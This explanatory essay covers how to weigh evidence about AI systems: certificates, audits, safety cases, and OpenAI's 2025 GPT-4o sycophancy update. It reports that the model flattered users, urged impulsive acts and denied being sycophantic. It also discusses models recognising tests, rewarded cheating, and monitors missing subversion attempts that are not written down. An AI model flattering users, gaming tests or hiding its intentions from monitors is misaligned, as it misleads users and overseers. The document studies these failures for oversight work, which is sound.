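EU law requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to an AI system. If a system continues to learn after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This rule works for a medical device whose maker can specify in advance what will change and within what limits. It is harder to apply to a general model, because further training in one subject can alter behaviour in others. A provider may therefore sincerely but wrongly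 regard an update as minor.

One alternative is to test more often. Desai describes a joint scheme by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the standards company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that requires technical tests every quarter. With an update every four weeks, quarterly tests would cover four of the 13 versions in a year instead of one, but the other nine would still reach customers before the next round. Desai welcomes the scheme but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack skill or independence.

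The better solution is probably to require each new version to pass some tests before release. A certifier would choose the tests and have them run automatically, and the certificate would lapse if the developer released a version that failed. Slower work, such as interviewing staff, could stay on an annual schedule. The certifier would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly, because developers would otherwise train their models on them. It would also need to compare the results with records of real use, since a model might learn to recognise the tests.

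Certifiers also need to hear about failures quickly. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is more than half the life of a version in this example. The experts who advised Newsom want to reduce this to 48 hours. If the state passed these reports to certifiers, they could suspend a certificate while the faulty version was still in use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of developers. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time and have to take much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and use methods that would work even if it tried to deceive them. The paper treats the first level as achievable now and the highest as a goal that will need further research. Readers who know the level can judge how thorough the audit was, which they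 couldn't do from a pass alone. A pass at the lowest level would be weak evidence against deliberate concealment, because a dishonest company could pass too.

Grades for the depth of an audit could confuse people if they looked like safety scores. A dangerous model might undergo a third-level audit and a harmless one a first-level audit, and a customer who thought the higher number meant a safer model would choose the dangerous one. The label would have to show the audit's result separately from its depth.

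For now, the hospital can use its contract to cover what the certificate leaves out. It can require the vendor to name the version the certifier examined, give notice before every update, and rerun an agreed set of patient questions on the new version. It can also ask for the right to keep the old version for a few weeks, so that its own doctors have time to read the new version's answers before patients do.

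## Combining the routes

The hospital adds two kinds of evidence to the vendor's certificate by asking for a test of each new version and a reading by its own doctors. Combining routes helps only if one can catch what another misses, and routes that look separate often share a weakness. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT passed several of OpenAI's checks because they had the same blind spot.

### The GPT-4o update

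GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Tests and a small user trial give good results, but some expert testers are uneasy | Tests |
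| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update with a short note | Developer's documents |
| 25–27 April | Users post examples of extreme flattery | Users' reports |
| 28 April | The press covers the complaints, and OpenAI starts to restore the previous version | Press |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a first explanation | Developer's documents |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a fuller account | Developer's documents |

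OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, had generally gone well. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate people. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI had no such pre-release test that could settle the matter, and it decided to trust the users' reactions.

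Those reactions could not have revealed the fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The model had been trained to win approval, and it did so in the A/B test. A flattering model is at least as likely as a candid one to do well in such a test, so the result had a likelihood ratio of at most 1 as evidence against flattery.

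The testers' unease was better evidence. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault in its manner, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%, which is easily enough to justify spending a week writing the missing test.

OpenAI's documents gave customers little warning. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive", but does not mention any limitations or any change in how the company used feedback. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, and it considered this one minor. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but that document describes only how OpenAI intends its models to behave.

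Users gave OpenAI a warning in March, when they began emailing its chief executive to say that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. After the April update, they complained more loudly and more specifically. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began the full rollback the next day. The flattery was easier to spot than the server faults that affected Claude later that year, which took weeks to trace.

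The first press coverage added almost nothing. Neowin (2025) relayed OpenAI's claim that the model had better "vibes", but noted that the company had published no new benchmark scores. By Monday, BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) had collected the complaints and criticised the release note. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that there was no easy fix.

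In November, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, which OpenAI's explanations had not mentioned. OpenAI had called it "more balanced", which may well be true compared with the version it had just withdrawn. A careful reader could have suspected the problem in April, because Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

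Certification, the fifth route, seems to have provided no evidence of the problem. OpenAI's account of its checks lists tests, expert reviews and user trials but no outside certificate, and there is no sign that any certificate then in force covered flattery. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would have concerned the company's procedures, and the European Union's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. An audit against OpenAI's own safety framework would probably also have missed the problem. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published nine days before the rollout began, tracks biological and chemical, hacking and self-improvement capabilities, and leaves persuasion to other policies.

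### When agreement adds something

If five people recommend a chatbot, the value of their agreement depends on how each of them formed their opinion. Alvin Goldman explained why in a 2001 paper on how laypeople can choose between experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once we know what the guru said, his followers are as likely to agree if his claim is false as if it is true. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, however many followers he has.

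The general rule for two favourable reports, A and B, is:

combined ratio = (ratio for A) × P(B favourable | A favourable, system sound) / P(B favourable | A favourable, system unsound)

If B always copies A, both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the second report adds no evidence. But Goldman required only partial independence. Someone who usually follows the guru but would have caught some of his mistakes adds some evidence when she agrees.

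Suppose a reviewer who judges for herself praises 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones, so her praise has a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose five such reviewers all praise a system that we had thought equally likely to be sound or unsound.

| How the five reached their opinions | Combined ratio | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged for herself | 32 | 97% |
| Four of them each had a 50% chance of copying the first | 5.5 | 85% |
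| Four of them copied the first | 2 | 67% |

Suppose a sixth reviewer tests the system herself and finds it poor, a verdict that is three times as likely if the system is unsound (60%) as if it is sound (20%). If the first five reviewers judged independently, confidence that the system is sound falls only from 97% to 91%. If four of them copied the other one, it falls from 67% to 40%, so her verdict outweighs all five favourable ones.

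Sources can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considered the March update to GPT-4o worth knowing about because it had reached second place on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena (Willison, 2025). The site's voters, the users in the April trial and the people who pressed the thumbs-up button were mostly strangers to one another. But they all rewarded answers they liked, so a flattering model could please all three groups. The expert testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, so their dissent deserved more weight than a simple count of opinions would have given it.

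BGR's reporter asked GPT-4o whether it was sycophantic, and it denied this. He then had it search the web, where it found the weekend's complaints, and asked for its opinion of them. This time it agreed that there was a problem. GPT-4o was clearly copying the complaints, so its second answer added no information to them.

Complaints may not be fully independent of each other, because people who have seen a viral screenshot start to look for flattery in their own chats. A new transcript still adds evidence if the chatbot could have replied without flattery, but a comment like "I've noticed this too" adds much less.

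### Where the developer's own tests reappear

A purchasing committee at the hospital might have a system card, a news story about the model, a brochure from the vendor and an audit report. All four could depend on one set of tests. The developer runs the tests and publishes the results in the system card, a reporter summarises the card, the vendor quotes the reporter, and the auditor samples the developer's records. If the developer marked the tests wrongly, all four favourable documents rest on the same mistake.

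Outside evaluators depend less on the developer, but they are seldom fully independent of it. ITPro reports that OpenAI gives the four organisations it admitted in November 2026 some of its evaluation data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. An evaluator who reruns the company's tests will reproduce any flaw in the questions, but one who writes new questions may find it. Transluce's assignment to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests is useful because a fault in them would affect every document that cites them.

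A person's own trial and a colleague's experience depend least on the developer's tests. They are still not independent of each other, because a model trained on users' approval is likely to impress both the person and the colleague.

For each favourable item, the committee can ask whether it would have been different if the developer's tests had been wrong. The system card, the news story and the brochure would have been the same. The audit report might have been different if the auditor repeated any of the tests. A trial on old patient messages would almost certainly have had a different result.

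### The routes compared

| Route | Claim it supports | Main dependence | Typical delay | What it misses | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests you run or commission | The system did this well on these tasks | The choice of tasks and the marking | Hours to weeks | Rare failures, and faults nobody thought to test for | A new version or a new kind of task |
| Developer's documents | The developer found these results | The developer's choice of what to test and publish | None at release, weeks or more for corrections | Anything the developer overlooked or left out | Any later change to the model or product |
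| Reports from others | The system did this for these people | What they noticed, and what access they had | Days for obvious faults, months for subtle ones | Errors that look like good answers, and often the cause | An update, or a user with different needs |
| Press coverage | This event took place | The reporter's sources and the editor's choice | Hours for announcements, months for investigations | How often such events happen | A repair, or a correction to the story |
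| Certificates | The company or product met this standard when examined | The certifier's strictness and who pays for it | Months to issue, up to a year between examinations | Everything outside the scope | A version or procedure the certifier has not seen |

The delays matter most just after an update. On the evening of 25 April, everything published about GPT-4o's behaviour described earlier versions, except a few sentences from OpenAI. Users could learn more about the new version only by trying it or hearing from others who had. Six months later, reporters had interviewed dozens of employees, but by then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. The slower routes are still worth waiting for when they concern the company, because its habits can outlast any one model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for example, showed how OpenAI weighed its testers' objections against its usage figures.

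### Changes that should reopen a judgement

OpenAI's release notes contain examples of most of the changes that can make earlier evidence unreliable:

- **The weights change.** When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations that had used them continued automatically on newer models.
- **The system prompt changes.** In January 2026, OpenAI altered GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational.
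- **A setting changes.** On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers in two modes. It unintentionally did the same to the mode for extended thinking, and restored that one on 4 February.
- **The product switches models.** In March 2026, ChatGPT began giving paying users the smaller GPT-5.4 mini once they had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
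- **The system gains tools or data.** OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 27 October 2026 announce that ChatGPT can read users' iCloud mail and update their calendars. The company had begun releasing a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in two of its products the day before.
- **People use it for something else.** In 2025, OpenAI found that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A model can need new tests although nobody has altered it.
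- **Someone finds a new failure.** In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated monitoring had flagged more of its content.

Small doubts about each update add up. Suppose a user is 97% confident in one version, each update has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, and no update repairs one. Her confidence should fall to 87% after one update and to 57% after five. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so a recommendation from the start of that year would have been worth little by the end.

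A user who reopens her judgement of an AI system may not need to repeat every test. If a chatbot gains access to email, she can test what it does with messages, including ones that contain instructions from a stranger. She has less reason to repeat her spelling tests. If the model's weights change, it makes sense to repeat a small sample of all her tests.

### Safety cases

A developer or regulator has to combine far more evidence than a user does, and many favourable results can make a missing one easy to overlook. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could also help AI companies regulate themselves and governments regulate the companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,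 Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the goal as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", so a case for a translation tool does not carry over to a medical one.

The author starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can be checked. For the hospital, the main claim might be that the chatbot is safe enough to answer patients' routine questions at night. That requires the chatbot to recognise an emergency, a nurse to receive the alert and respond in time, and the vendor not to change the model without notice. A test on old messages supports the first claim, a drill supports the second, and the contract supports the third. Critics can then object to a particular step, and they can easily see if any of the three claims lacks evidence.

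Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that its team will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting the company's safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Some of the claims depend on others. If the fourth is false, the evidence for the third is much weaker, because a clean record may mean only that nobody could see the attempts. Treating the four claims as separate assurances would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

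The same problem affects safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including aligned behaviour, sealed test environments and monitoring, so that one can prevent harm if another fails. If three layers each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together in 1 in 1,000 cases. But if a shared weakness also defeats all three in 1% of cases, they fail together in about 11 in 1,000. Anyone who multiplies the three rates in a safety case has to show that no such weakness exists, which may be harder than measuring the rates.

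### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare something close to a safety case before the reinforcement learning stage of training. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, the guidelines have three parts:

- Alignment, which includes cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating and setting limits on how often models may recognise a test.
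- Containment, which includes attacking the company's own test environments to find gaps.
- Monitoring, which includes live alerts that can pause training. OpenAI also wants records that agents cannot alter.

Several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the training run. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, and that the managers' performance reviews would consider the safety case and incident handling.

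OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. The September guidelines also did not cover how models are used after training. By 18 November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

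Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that list risks and answer them one by one, because such a list may be incomplete. The proposal leaves all vetoes with senior management, and he would also give them to the board and technical staff. He wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

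The GPT-4o update suggests that safety cases can expose missing evidence for known risks but protect much less against risks that nobody has written down. A safety case built on the dangers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have listed flattery. One built on OpenAI's Model Spec would have listed it but had no test for it, and a reviewer would have had to decide whether to release the model anyway.

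Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and promises to keep incidents few. He thinks OpenAI should first guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems, and that if it can't, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. His distinction is sensible, but it works only if the developer can say in advance how bad an accident could be. After the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders have reason to check such an estimate.

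OpenAI has since moved towards Heelan's position. On 30 November, it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would be whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. Under this rule, a weak safety case would be a reason not to build. But until other developers agree to the same thresholds, the company that writes the safety case also decides whether it is good enough.

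### A translator's letters

A translator wants to know whether she can skim the chatbot's translations of routine letters instead of checking every line. She assumes that it makes a serious error in either 1% or 5% of letters, and that the two rates are equally likely. She tries it on 60 old letters and finds no serious error. The chance of that is 55% at the lower rate and 4.6% at the higher one, a ratio of about 12, so she is now 92% confident in the lower rate.

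The translator's colleague has used the same chatbot for letters all year and is happy with it. The colleague did not check every line, so her report might have a ratio of 1.5, which raises the translator's confidence to 95%. The system card includes no test of Portuguese letters, and a favourable newspaper article only repeats the card, so the translator gives both a ratio of 1.

Suppose the harm from relying on the worse chatbot would be nine times the benefit of relying on the better one. She then needs more than 90% confidence to switch to quick reads, and she has it. For leases she might need 99%, and she has tested only letters, so she keeps checking every line. When the release notes list a new model, she returns to full checks until she has repeated the trial. If the chatbot suddenly praised her drafts for a week, that would be another reason to return to full checks, even if the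 notes listed no change.

### An auditor's signature

An auditor working inside a developer has to decide whether to endorse the claim that its models never tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. The company's monitor has flagged no attempts. To find out how much evidence that provides, she plants simulated attempts in the records. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the attempts in which the model writes down its intention, but only 20% of the rest.

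She considers a model that has made three real attempts and assumes that the monitor would catch or miss each one independently. If the model wrote down its intentions, the monitor would miss all three only 0.1% of the time. Starting from even odds, a clean record would make her 99.9% confident that there were no attempts. If the model did not write down its intentions, the monitor would miss all three 51% of the time, and the same record would raise her confidence only to 66%.

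She might learn from staff interviews which case she is in, but under terms like Apollo's she might not be able to publish what she hears. Apollo may at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's own conclusions.

An auditor in this position should sign a narrower statement, that the monitor found no attempts in which a model states its intention. She should publish both catch rates and the requests the company refused. Before endorsing the broader claim, she would need evidence that does not depend on the monitor, such as her own reading of a random sample of sessions.

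### A regulator and a change of personality

Suppose a regulator of consumer chatbots must decide whether a developer may release a new personality to all 500 million of its users at once. If the update has a fault that harms one user in 10,000, a full release could harm 50,000 people.

A developer can miss harm during a small release if it doesn't look for it. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release, and its users were pleased, but at the time the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The regulator should therefore specify what the developer has to look for, and combine three checks that can fail for different reasons. First, the developer reports a result for every kind of behaviour that its own specification forbids. Second, an outside evaluator tests the same version with new questions. Third, during the small release, the developer searches conversations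 for signs of harm as well as satisfaction, and gives the evaluator enough of the records to check the search.

If the developer's tests and the evaluator's each catch half of all serious faults, and the small release catches 60%, then 10% of the faults get past all three. If the evaluator only reruns the developer's tests, 20% get through. The regulator can thus halve the number of missed faults by requiring the evaluator to use new questions.

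A fixed schedule of reviews would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI began to withdraw it after four days. Under European rules, OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise them when further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk, but a developer could argue that a friendlier tone is not a new capability. The regulator would do better to list the events that require a new review, including changes in personality. It could then approve the release for 1% of users for two weeks, then for everyone else if all three checks were clear.
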